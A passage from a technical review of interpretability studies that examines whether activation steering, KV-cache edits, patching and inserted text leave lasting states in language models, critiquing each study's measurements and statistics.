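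The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, although it never identified cats or bread. A general disturbance would not explain this, because it would let the model detect at most that something had changed. The explanatory document had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B, where it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The experiments differ in at least three ways that may explain why this result seems to conflict with Vitenko's. Vitenko steered only 3% to 5% of the tokens, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered a whole exchange. Vitenko also added the vector about 70% of the way through the model, where few layers remain to read the altered entries. Most importantly, Vitenko measured ordinary tokens in mathematical reasoning, for which the altered information may have been irrelevant. A cache entry can have no visible effect for a long time,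 then affect the output when a later question produces a query that matches it.

Ferrara's experiment with trained reporters supports this explanation. The text was the model's normal answer in every condition, so only the cache contained information about which emotion Ferrara had injected. Without training, the models never named pain, sadness or fear. After Ferrara trained a small set of additional weights on 80 tasks, the models named the right condition in all trials on 40 new tasks. Training changed how the models used the information in the cache, but the information itself stayed the same. An unchanged output therefore does not show that the cache has returned to normal.

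Shih and colleagues provide the clearest example of the cache passing on a usable state. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal value of this bit at the token where the model had just written it, but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

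In the first version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect, so the altered value reached the next step through attention. In the second version, the model wrote the states itself and followed the edited course in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps. The text may have carried the effect after the brief cache edit, because the model had by then written down a state that followed from it.

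### Replacing the cache at every step

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the cache to give a model a different persona. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a terse emergency nurse, but overwrote its cache with entries recorded while the same model was playing Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. The question was always why a sourdough starter had died. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "I'm so sorry", in each of ten 50-token samples.

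| Layers replaced | Typical phrases per 100 words | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

A low share of distinct words means the text repeats itself, as in "three months, three months, three months". Replacing the middle layers was the only change that transferred Priya's style without much repetition. The count of hesitations and repeated apologies is an imperfect measure, since these could also come from damaged text.

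The transplanted entries came from a run in which Priya had already written her own answer, so they also contained information about her words, and the experiment mixed the two carriers. To separate them, Sun and colleagues ran the nurse and Priya versions on identical tokens and copied entries from one to the other. They measured whether an activation at layer 28 was closer to the average for the nurse or for Priya, with positive values meaning closer to Priya. Replacing the entries in layers 9 to 20 gave 3.60, almost the same as the 3.83 in the original experiment, so the internal shift did not depend on importing Priya's words. However, the shared text came from a run with the altered cache, so this control did not test an altered cache with the original text.

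Sun and colleagues also let the model continue for 150 tokens. With layers 9 to 20 replaced, the rate of typical phrases was 16.7 per 100 words over the first 40 words and 11.9 over the whole text. The rates in ordinary runs with the Priya prompt were almost the same, at 17.5 and 11.7. This check used only three samples with the altered cache and five ordinary ones. It also can't show whether the persona would last by itself, because the researchers overwrote the cache at every step. A test of brief steering would stop overwriting after, say, 20 tokens and track the persona in the text that follows.

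*Memory Inception* (2026) describes a related test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which extra entries stayed attached to the cache while a long text in the opposite style preceded the answer. As the text grew longer, the average effect of these entries on six personality traits stayed fairly stable, whereas the effect of a written prompt declined. Because the intervention again never ended, the result shows that cache entries can keep their effect despite a long contrary text, but not that the model maintains a state.

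### Misleading measurements at the next token

Sun and colleagues turned to the cache because pushes at a single layer did not seem to last. At each token, they pushed the layer 28 activation toward Priya, then measured the difference between the next token's activation at that layer and the pushed one. The pushes had an average length of 17.8. The difference was as long as the push (a ratio of 1.00) and pointed almost directly away from Priya. They interpret this as the model restoring its original state.

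The measurement would look the same without any restoring force, because the push cannot reach the next token's activation at the layer where they applied it. If the ordinary change from one token to the next has length $n$ and is at right angles to a push of length $f$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{f^2+n^2}}{f}.$$

With $n=5$, this gives 1.04 for a push of 17.8 and 1.60 for a push of 4. Sun and colleagues measured 1.00 and 1.64. Whatever the model does, the ratio is close to 1 when the push is much longer than the ordinary change.

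Morise's experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows how the opposite mistake can arise. Morise added a vector at layer 16 for a single token while the model processed a prepared text, then used a sparse autoencoder to identify the active features and calculated how much their pattern differed from the pattern in a set of target questions. At the next token, this difference depended on the vector's strength in almost the same way as at the token where Morise added it, so the vector's effect appears to persist when the results are plotted.

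Morise explains that the apparent persistence came from the measurement window. Each reading covered four tokens, so the reading at the next token still included the pushed one. If the reading were a simple average, a push of 8 at one token would add 2 to the reading at that token and at each of the next three, and nothing after that. Morise concludes that the real carry-over seems small. But the reading at the next token was also taken at layer 16, where no carry-over through the cache was possible as long as the text was fixed. A better test would start the window after the pushed token and measure a later layer.

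Morise also let the model choose one token freely at the moment of the push and fed that token back instead of the prepared one. The curves hardly changed, and Morise infers that lasting control requires repeated steering. A single replaced token in a window of four is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. In the refusal example from Zhu and Zhu, the first word probably mattered a great deal, because it committed the model to a particular kind of response.

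### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

While a model processes a single token, a push seems to remain dependent on the added vector. Shih and colleagues found this by subtracting the vector at a later layer. They built eight steering directions for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from four tasks such as translating a word into Spanish. Seven directions per model had a clear effect, which gave fourteen cases.

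The subtraction removes the copy of the vector that the residual stream carries forward and leaves only the layers' response to it. In all fourteen cases, subtracting before late in the network eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the researchers waited to subtract until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, the layers may already have written the answer into the stream, which would not require a lasting task state. Matched comparison vectors also began to affect the answer at earlier blocks, so a surviving effect is not specific evidence of such a state.

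This counts against the view that the push quickly triggers a self-sustaining change. The effect seems to depend on the vector itself being present through most of the model's layers. However, subtracting the whole vector can remove too much. If the layers had already cancelled 40% of it, the subtraction would leave a push of 40% in the opposite direction, which could hide a weak state that the model was sustaining on its own. Subtracting only the part of the vector that remains would avoid this.

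The experiment also measured only the answer that directly followed the prompt, so it does not show what happens over hundreds of generated tokens. But it clarifies that prefix steering is brief only in the number of tokens steered. Zhu and Zhu never subtracted their vector, so even when they steered a single token, the vector could still affect all later layers and alter that token's cache entries in each of them. Subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it, then letting the model generate text, would show how many of these altered entries the lasting effect requires.

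## Divergence, switching and recovery during generation

When a model writes its own text, a small internal difference can change a word, and every later word then depends on that change. *Chaos in reason* studies this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team added tiny random vectors to a prompt's embeddings to create several nearly identical starting points. The model always picked the most likely token, so sampling could not make the runs diverge.

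The team then compared the final-layer activations of pairs of runs. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their activations stayed small or shrank. Eventually the runs produced different tokens and the distance jumped. The team estimated a Lyapunov exponent by fitting exponential growth to the distance, but a sudden jump fits an exponential curve poorly. The estimate is negative while the texts match and becomes positive once they differ. They therefore also used a more robust measure, the number of tokens before the texts first differ.

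### How picking a token hides a difference

Suppose the most likely token leads the runner-up by 0.5 in logits, and the disturbance changes this lead by 0.001. The model still picks the same token, so the next step starts from the same embedding. But the disturbance remains in the prompt's cache entries and slightly shifts the lead at later tokens too. The text stays the same until the model reaches a token where the lead is so small that the shift reverses it. The two runs then pick different tokens, and from then on their inputs differ by the distance between the embeddings of different tokens.

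An exponent computed across such a jump depends mostly on how many tokens before the jump are included in the average. If the distance stays at 0.001 for 180 tokens and jumps to 0.5 at the next, it has grown by a factor of 500. The exponent is then 0.034 per token when averaged over all 181 tokens, but 0.62 when averaged over the last ten.

While the texts agree, the displacement may grow for a while, but the architecture limits it, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. The disturbance can reach a later token only through attention, so it moves up at least one layer each time. In a 28-layer model it can make at most 28 such moves, however long the text is. Attention weights also sum to 1, so a longer text does not raise the limit on any single token's displacement.

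How the wait before the first different word changes with the size of the push could show whether the process is chaotic. Across layers, the team found that the displacement was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push. So if close choices between words turn up at random, halving the push should halve the chance of a different word at each token and double the average wait. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, halving the push would add only about seven tokens to the wait. Testing this would require more precise arithmetic, because 16-bit rounding hides pushes much smaller than the team's, and much larger ones change the first word immediately.

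The team also restricted attention to the most recent $w$ tokens. With $w=1$, the disturbance could not reach later tokens and the texts never differed. With other very short windows, the texts differed almost immediately, and with long ones, after a delay. At intermediate lengths, they never differed, because the disturbed prompt had left the window while the two runs were still producing the same words.

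Because information can move only a limited number of tokens from one layer to the next, a disturbance at the end of the prompt can affect at most the next $28(w-1)$ tokens if the text stays the same, or 280 tokens for $w=11$. After that, the two runs have identical activations, so the return is exact even though nothing has pulled the state back.

### Which components stretch a difference

To find out where differences grow within a single pass through the model, the team computed the Jacobian of each component separately. Attention responds to a change $\delta X$ in its inputs in two ways:

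$$\delta Y=(\delta A)\,XW+A\,(\delta X)\,W,$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights and $W$ combines the value and output matrices. In the second term, the old weights average the changed inputs, which cannot stretch a difference by more than $W$ does. In the first term, the weights themselves change, and this can amplify a difference further. The first term would vanish if each head put all its weight on one token. In fact the weights were fairly spread out, with 40% to 80% of the maximum possible entropy.

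The largest factor by which attention stretched a change to the whole sequence was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This growth is compatible with a fixed limit on the stretch at each token, because if a change to one early token shifts $N$ later tokens by the same amount, their combined displacement is $\sqrt N$ times that of a single token.

The MLPs also had a largest stretching factor above 1 in every layer. By the team's average measure, they amplified randomly oriented pushes in all but the first few layers, and most strongly near the end. Normalisation works against this. Its Jacobian is

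$$J=\frac1S\left(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right),\qquad S=\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt D},$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the activation $x$. It removes the part of the difference that lies along $x$ and divides the rest by $S$. The residual connection carries the original difference past both steps. The team found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

A model can have a component with a factor above 1 without being expansive as a whole. If $S$ is 5 and an MLP stretches its normalised input by a factor of 3, the MLP adds a change 0.6 times as long as the original difference. These factors describe growth across layers, so they cannot show that a difference grows from one generated token to the next.

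### A loop without discrete words

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a system in which no discrete choice interrupts the growth of small differences. Instead of picking a token, the software averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average back as the next input. The prompt stays fixed and each average replaces the last one, so the state has a constant size and can return to an earlier value. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is a vector of 896 numbers that follows

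$$x_{t+1}=E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\big(z(x_t)/T\big),$$

where $E$ contains the token embeddings, $z$ the logits and $T$ is the temperature. The Jacobian of one step is

$$\frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J_h .$$

Here $J_h$ describes how the final activation changes with the input, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities. The covariance is large when several tokens with different embeddings have substantial probability, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it.

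The formula also shows why discrete token choices suppress small differences. When one token leads by $\Delta$, the factor $\Sigma_p/T$ shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/T}/T$ at low temperature. With $\Delta=1$ and $T=0.1$, this expression is about 0.0005, so most of a difference disappears in one step. Near a tie, the factor grows like $1/T$ as the temperature falls. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop picks a single token at each step, and small differences affect the outcome only at ties.

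Jones found chaos at intermediate temperatures in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To measure the Lyapunov exponent, Jones ran a second copy of the loop one millionth away from the first and reset it to that distance after every step. In one set of runs with the smallest model, the median exponent of the chaotic loops was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a difference of $10^{-10}$ grows to 0.01 in about 61 steps. The largest exponent in a scan of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.64. Most of these scans combined temperature with steering, but temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

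The exponents also predicted the effect of rounding. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers affects rounding, and it depends on how many requests the processor handles together. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only that number. The most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The chaotic runs diverged close to the step their exponents implied.

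Jones stresses that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system. When Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 school mathematics problems this way, changing the grouping altered 2.3% of its answers, compared with 21% when it reasoned with averaged embeddings. This comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the model solved 89% of the problems with ordinary generation and at most 30% with averages. When the same set-up fed back only the most likely token, changing the grouping still altered 17.6% of the answers.

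### The disagreement about the exponent

In November 2026, after both studies had appeared, Farid wrote that nobody had measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation in a language model. Yet a table in the same paper lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured and cites both studies. The two statements are compatible if "divergence" means only that nearby runs separate. Jones measured exponents, but for a loop with a fixed context. *Chaos in reason* studied ordinary generation, but its evidence is the jump and the wait before it, and it gives no reliable exponential rate. So Farid's statement still seems right for ordinary generation.

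It is less clear whether one number could describe the process. Farid proposes computing the full set of exponents for a model the size of GPT-2 with standard methods based on Jacobians. But the model's choice of token stays the same until a change is large enough to alter which token is most likely, and at a tie the derivative does not exist. Jacobians would therefore miss the jumps that separate the texts. The distribution of waiting times for pushes of several sizes would describe ordinary generation better, with runs that differ only in rounding as a baseline.

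### Switching between true and false answers

With random sampling, one prompt can lead to both true and false answers without any perturbation. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used such prompts to test whether false answers behave like an attractor. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a keyword search sorted the completions into true, false and other. Of these prompts, 27 had at least two true and at least two false completions. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to Naypyidaw in some runs and Yangon in others. Twelve of the 27 prompts had a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, and another eight asked about invented people or theories.

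The predicted probabilities in true and false runs were necessarily identical before the first generated token, because the prompt was the same, and usually differed sharply right after it. Akarlar interprets this pattern as an early commitment to one of two paths, but any model that takes its own output as input will make different predictions after "Yangon" than after "Naypyidaw".

The patching experiment is more informative. At the first generated token, Akarlar replaced one layer's activation with the activation from a run with the opposite outcome (true or false), then let the model continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer in each direction, three for each of eight prompts. Corruption worked best at layer 20, where 87.5% of true runs became false, and correction worked best at layer 24, where 33.3% of false runs became true. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% for corruption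 and 16.0% for correction. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

### Comparing the patches with chance

Both peaks could be partly luck, since each is the highest rate among 28 layers. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16% and all trials were independent, at least one layer would reach 33.3% about 55% of the time. The same calculation for corruption gives about a 58% chance that at least one layer reaches 87.5%. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

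Two further experiments repeated the patch at layer 20. One varied which token was patched, and the other varied how many successive tokens were patched. The table gives the results for patching a single token.

| Experiment | False runs corrected | True runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of tokens | 29.2% | 58–67% across all tokens |
| Comparison of durations | 12.5% | 58.3% |

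The corruption rate of 87.5% did not recur. The spread in the correction rates also weakens the claim that leaving the basin requires a sustained push. That claim is based on a rise from 3 corrected runs out of 24 with one patched token to 8 with four (p ≈ 0.17, Fisher's exact test). In the comparison of tokens, a single patch already corrected 7 of 24 runs.

In Akarlar's controls for correction, the model answered correctly in 10.4% of 48 new samples without a patch. Patches from a different prompt, or from another false run of the same prompt, gave 12.5%. The best layer's rate was higher than the unpatched rate (p = 0.025, not adjusted for choosing the best of 28 layers). The average over all layers was 16.0%, well within the 95% confidence interval for the unpatched rate (4.5% to 22.2%).

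The corruption experiment had no matching control. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the same 10.4%, which is how often the model is right without a patch. It should be compared with how often the model is wrong without one. In the original samples, the 27 prompts led to 297 false answers out of 540, or 55%. The corruption rate was 54.2% in the least effective layer and 68.5% on average. The average is higher than 55%, but the eight prompts in the patching experiment may have been unusually hard. Even the eight of the 27 prompts with the fewest true answers had a true rate of 16% in the original samples, above the 10.4% in the control. Those eight had a false rate of at least 74%, which is higher than the average corruption rate.

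The asymmetry can also arise without any basins, because the model naturally gives false answers more often than true ones. If each patch merely made the model answer afresh, 55% of true runs would become false and 32% of false runs would become true, matching the natural rates over the 27 prompts. Patching true runs with activations from other true runs and counting the false answers would show how much corruption comes from the disturbance alone.

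The text already written may also keep the model on its answer. By the time of the patch, the model has written its first token, which stays in the context. Farid found a similar problem when GPT-2 repeated itself. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. Farid explains that the context keeps the model repeating itself, while a change of temperature affects only the next choice. In the Myanmar example, a patched run that has begun to write "Yangon" would have to contradict its own text to become correct. Forcing an unpatched model to begin with the first token of a false run would show how strongly the text alone commits the model to the false answer.

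Akarlar also reports that the activation at the end of the prompt predicts how often the model will answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.776 across the 61 prompts. Within the three largest prompt categories, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant. The activation may therefore mostly indicate what kind of question the model is answering, which is not evidence of a basin.

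The evidence for attractors is stronger in the loop that Jones studied than in the patching experiment. At one setting of temperature and steering, a computer-assisted proof established that the loop has two attractors, one that repeats "is it" and one that repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". The proof also showed that every state within an extremely small neighbourhood of each attractor converges to it. The patching experiment did not test whether different displaced states converge, and its context kept growing.

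### Restarts while the steering continues

A model can also return to its topic while the disturbance is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks, such as organising a closet, while using sparse autoencoder directions to steer them toward an unrelated subject at every generated token. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. The team adjusted the steering strength for each direction until the first attempt scored about 30.

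In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, though it still included an odd mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered runs and improved its answer in 3.8%. The improvement rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The models also differed in architecture and training, so size may not be the reason. No restarts occurred in 7,892 runs without steering. Steering with directions from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6% over 278 runs, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Steering strength did matter, since weak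 steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text incoherent.

### What triggers a restart

To test whether the steering itself triggers the restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginning of a steered, off-topic answer to an unsteered copy of the model. The studies of brief steering also used this condition, in which the text is altered but the cache is normal. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of runs, depending on how much of the answer it was given, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. Steered runs on the same prompts restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

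Recent on-topic text may not fully explain how the model stays on topic after a successful restart. For 447 such restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared continuations written under the same steering. The continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, and 54.5 after the corrected text itself. The team concludes that recent on-topic words account for about half of the improvement.

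Selection could explain some of the other half. A restart entered this comparison only if the second attempt improved, while the continuations after the on-topic passage included failures. Generating new continuations from the moment of each restart would make the comparison fairer. The model's own correction may also be a more effective prompt than a generic on-topic passage.

### The features that are active before a restart

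The team looked for internal features that might take part in the restart. They paired the model's answers with either the right question or a wrong one and selected 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between the two cases. They then switched these features off during steering.

| Condition | Runs | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
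| 26 selected features switched off | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features switched off | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active, so the reduction is unlikely to come from general damage. But most restarts still occurred, and the team does not claim to have found a monitoring circuit. On 20 new prompts, switching off all 26 features lowered the number of improved answers from 12 of 239 to 9 of 238, too small a difference to confirm the effect. Only about half of the features were more active in off-topic text, and switching off either half had a similar effect.

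In 146 runs with a successful restart, the average activity of the 26 features was 4.4 times as high during the off-topic part as in runs that answered correctly from the start, and 2.1 times as high after the restart. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model still represents the influence of the steering. But the off-topic text also remains in the context, and it could keep the features active because they were selected for responding to mismatched answers.

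### Why a restart is not a passive return

A passive return to an attractor happens after a push has ended. Here the steering continues throughout generation, so the steered model follows a different update rule from the unsteered one. The model returns to its topic by writing a sentence that changes its own input. The measurements also do not show a return to the original internal state, since the selected features remain unusually active and the corrected answer can contain traces of the steering.

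Instructions also affect restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of runs with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the success rate per restart stayed similar. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but no higher success rate. A model can therefore become more likely to announce a mistake without becoming better at recovering from it.

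The experiment with the unsteered copy is closer to a test of passive return, because neither the vector nor an altered cache was present. Most of those runs did not restart, but some may have drifted back to the topic with no comment in the text. The team tried a second judge that was meant to detect these silent recoveries as well. On the responses it scored highest, this judge averaged 8.2 out of 10 and a human rater averaged 3.3, so the team did not use it to estimate how often silent recovery occurs.

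## Short inserted texts and shifts in long conversations

McKenzie and colleagues perturbed an unsteered model with text alone by giving it the beginning of an off-topic answer. A researcher can similarly let a model write for a while, insert a short passage, let the model continue as before, and compare the result with a run without the passage. This method keeps the activations natural and also works on commercial models whose internals are inaccessible. But the passage stays in the context, so a lasting change may be a continuing response to it rather than a state that sustains itself.

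### Loops with three kinds of memory

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted passages while gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, repeatedly read its own output. The study comprises 37 experiments. At step $t$, the model reads a text $X_t$ and writes a reply $Y_t$, and a rule $N$ turns both into the next text:

$$Y_t\sim P(\cdot\mid X_t),\qquad X_{t+1}=N(X_t,Y_t).$$

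The append rule adds each reply to the end of the text. The replace rule keeps only the latest reply. The dialogue rule adds each reply with a speaker label, and the model plays both a curious user and a helpful assistant. In the standard version, the software keeps only the last 12,000 characters. In the append loop, the model is told to continue the text. In one replace loop it is told to paraphrase the text, and in the other to summarise and negate it.

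The main runs had 30 steps, with the passage inserted halfway through. It usually came from late in another run of the same loop, so it resembled text the model might have written anyway. Kaplanski calls these passages adversarial, although they contain no instructions to the model.

Kaplanski tracked each run by using a separate model to turn the last 4,000 characters of text into a vector, called an embedding, and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. A run counted as "switched" if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same start. Because the study measured embeddings of text rather than activations, it cannot show whether gpt-4o-mini's internal state returned. The clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. Another clustering method found only one or two dense regions in the append loop, so some switches may be movements within a single region.

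### Subtracting the random background

Because the model samples its words, undisturbed runs with the same start also diverge. In the append loop, two such runs ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. Kaplanski subtracted this background rate from the switching rate. Each row of the table is based on 200 runs.

| Inserted tokens | Switched | Above background | Jumped at insertion and stayed |
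|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Half the runs switched at about 40 tokens (95% interval 8.5 to 242), but most of that switching is background. Kaplanski stresses that the excess over background never reached 50 points. That is a demanding standard, since the excess would be only 65.3 points if every run switched. If the passage redirects some runs for certain and the others switch at the background rate, a switching rate of 67% means that the passage redirected about half of the runs.

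The content of the inserted passage affected how often switching occurred. In a smaller experiment on the append loop, text from another run led to switching in 54% of cases, compared with 24% for an unrelated encyclopedia-style paragraph and 18% for random words. The last two rates are below the background rate of 34.7%, which suggests that the background differs between experiments and has to be measured in each. Kaplanski repeated the comparison with gpt-4.1-nano and again found more switching for text from another run (38%) than for random words (18%). The replication did not cover the dose response, the background rate or the persistence of the effect.

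In the dialogue loop, 62% of runs switched after five tokens of unrelated text. Longer insertions did not consistently raise the rate, which was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400. One would expect such a flat curve if undisturbed dialogues also often ended in different clusters. The 34.7% background rate cannot rule out this explanation because it applies only to the append loop.

### Jumps that last

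After a 400-token insertion in the append loop, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. At the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 were elsewhere. Kaplanski reports that about 36% of all runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster, but these counts give 28% (56 of 200).

The 13 returns are weak evidence of an attractor because the first reading after the insertion includes the passage itself. At 400 tokens, the passage fills about 1,600 of the 4,000 characters measured. Once newer replies push it out of this window, the reading can move back even if the model's replies never shifted. The final reading doesn't have this problem because its window contains only replies written after the insertion.

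Lasting jumps were more common when the software kept the entire text. At 400 tokens, keeping it raised the share of runs that jumped and stayed in the new cluster from 16% to 29%. At 1,500 tokens, the share with the full text was 51%. If any cluster other than the original counts, the shares with the full text were 53% and 79%. Kaplanski's explanation is that the 12,000-character limit deletes the passage and the model then drifts back to its usual course.

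That explanation does not fit the 400-token runs. With the full text, 68% of runs jumped at insertion, compared with 34.5% with the limit, but about the same share of jumps lasted (43% and 46%), so the difference arose at insertion. By Kaplanski's estimate, the text was then about 10,000 characters long, still below the limit even with the passage added, so both versions of the loop should have behaved alike. If Kaplanski clustered the two experiments separately, different cluster boundaries could explain the gap.

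### Why the replace loops looked so fragile

Kaplanski first perturbed the replace loops, which keep only the model's latest reply, by substituting the passage for that reply. Between 90% and 100% of runs switched. But the substitution restarted each run from a different text, so the high rate doesn't measure how strongly the model resists a perturbation.

In a second version, the software removed the passage after one step but kept the model's reply. Switching in the replace loops fell to between 12% and 32%. The table compares the two methods, with 50 runs per condition.

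| Loop | Inserted tokens | Passage kept as the reply | Passage shown for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Showing the passage for one step is the closest text equivalent of a brief pulse of light or a brief activation edit, because the passage is then removed and can affect later steps only through the reply written while it was visible. In the append loop, switching rates after this single exposure were close to the background rate of 34.7%, so it may have had almost no lasting effect. The comparison is rough because the background rate comes from a different experiment.

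Kaplanski attributes the low rates in the replace loops (12% to 32%) to attractors that erase the passage's influence within a few steps. However, some or all of this switching could be random, because Kaplanski did not subtract a background rate. The study lists 0% for the undisturbed controls, but this is presumably because the analysis compared each control with itself.

### Conversations that settle

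In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied conversations between two models. They define attractor states as stable sets of behaviours, independent of topic, into which conversations settle. In the basic set-up, two copies of the same model debated one of 20 topics, such as zoos or school uniforms, usually for 20 turns, with one copy supporting a position and the other opposing it. They again measured embeddings of the text, after subtracting the average for each topic.

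Conversations by different models began in the same region and moved apart. Each model also developed recognisable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. The same pattern appeared when both copies had neutral roles. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions.

Their numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. For each model $A$, they divide the mean squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model $B$ by $W_A$, the spread of $A$'s own final replies. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. But the score equals

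$$1+\frac{W_B}{W_A}+\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets, so it exceeds 1 even if the centres coincide. Only the last term measures how far apart the centres are. Calculated from the published spreads, it ranges from about 0.3 for Nemotron to 1.1 for Gemini Flash. The models do differ, but their regions are broad compared with the distances between them.

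If a state attracted conversations regardless of topic, conversations on different topics should also become more alike. The spread across topics shrank between the first and last turns for three models but grew for the other five.

The additional runs with other seeds and roles show that the end points are reproducible, but not that a conversation would return to them after a disturbance, because no settled conversation was disturbed. Debates between different models come closer to a perturbation test because each model's partner acts as a constant disturbance. On average, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together than those from their separate debates with themselves. Some of this difference is expected because two replies in the same conversation respond to the same points.

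Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end points, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Chance can also produce such movement, because the calculation measures both the movement and the distance from the same randomly varying end point. If the random variance of each model's end point equaled the squared distance between their typical end points, the expected movement without any influence would be about a third of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more often, which is better evidence of influence.

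To test for a return, one could replace the partner with a copy of the first model after ten turns. The earlier exchange would remain in the context, but the push would have ended.

### Clustering without attraction

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) measured activations directly but did not apply a perturbation. Vasilenko started with a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that defines an AI agent's identity, priorities and memory. Vasilenko compared it with seven paraphrases and with seven similar documents about other agents, including a financial analyst and a fitness coach. Llama 3.1 8B processed each document once, and Vasilenko averaged its activations over all tokens at three layers.

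The original and its paraphrases formed a tight cluster. At layer 24, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was 0.007 within this cluster and 0.022 between it and the other documents. The result was similar in Gemma 2 9B. Despite the paper's title, Vasilenko claims only that the activations for these documents lie close together, not that anything pulls them toward a fixed point.

Similar inputs usually produce similar activations, so paraphrases should cluster in any model that represents their content. This clustering does not establish attraction, which requires the effect of a small displacement to shrink. Suppose two paraphrases start at 0 and 0.1 on a line, two unrelated documents start at 10 and 10.1, and each layer doubles every number. After three layers, the points are at 0, 0.8, 80 and 80.8. The two clusters are still separate, but the paraphrases are eight times as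 far apart, and a small displacement of any point would also have grown eightfold.

Between layers 8 and 24 in Llama, the distance between paraphrases fell from 0.0106 to 0.0070, and the distance to the other documents fell from 0.0260 to 0.0221. The distance between paraphrases fell proportionally more, but this does not show that a layer would correct a push, since the layers may just make documents with the same meaning more alike.

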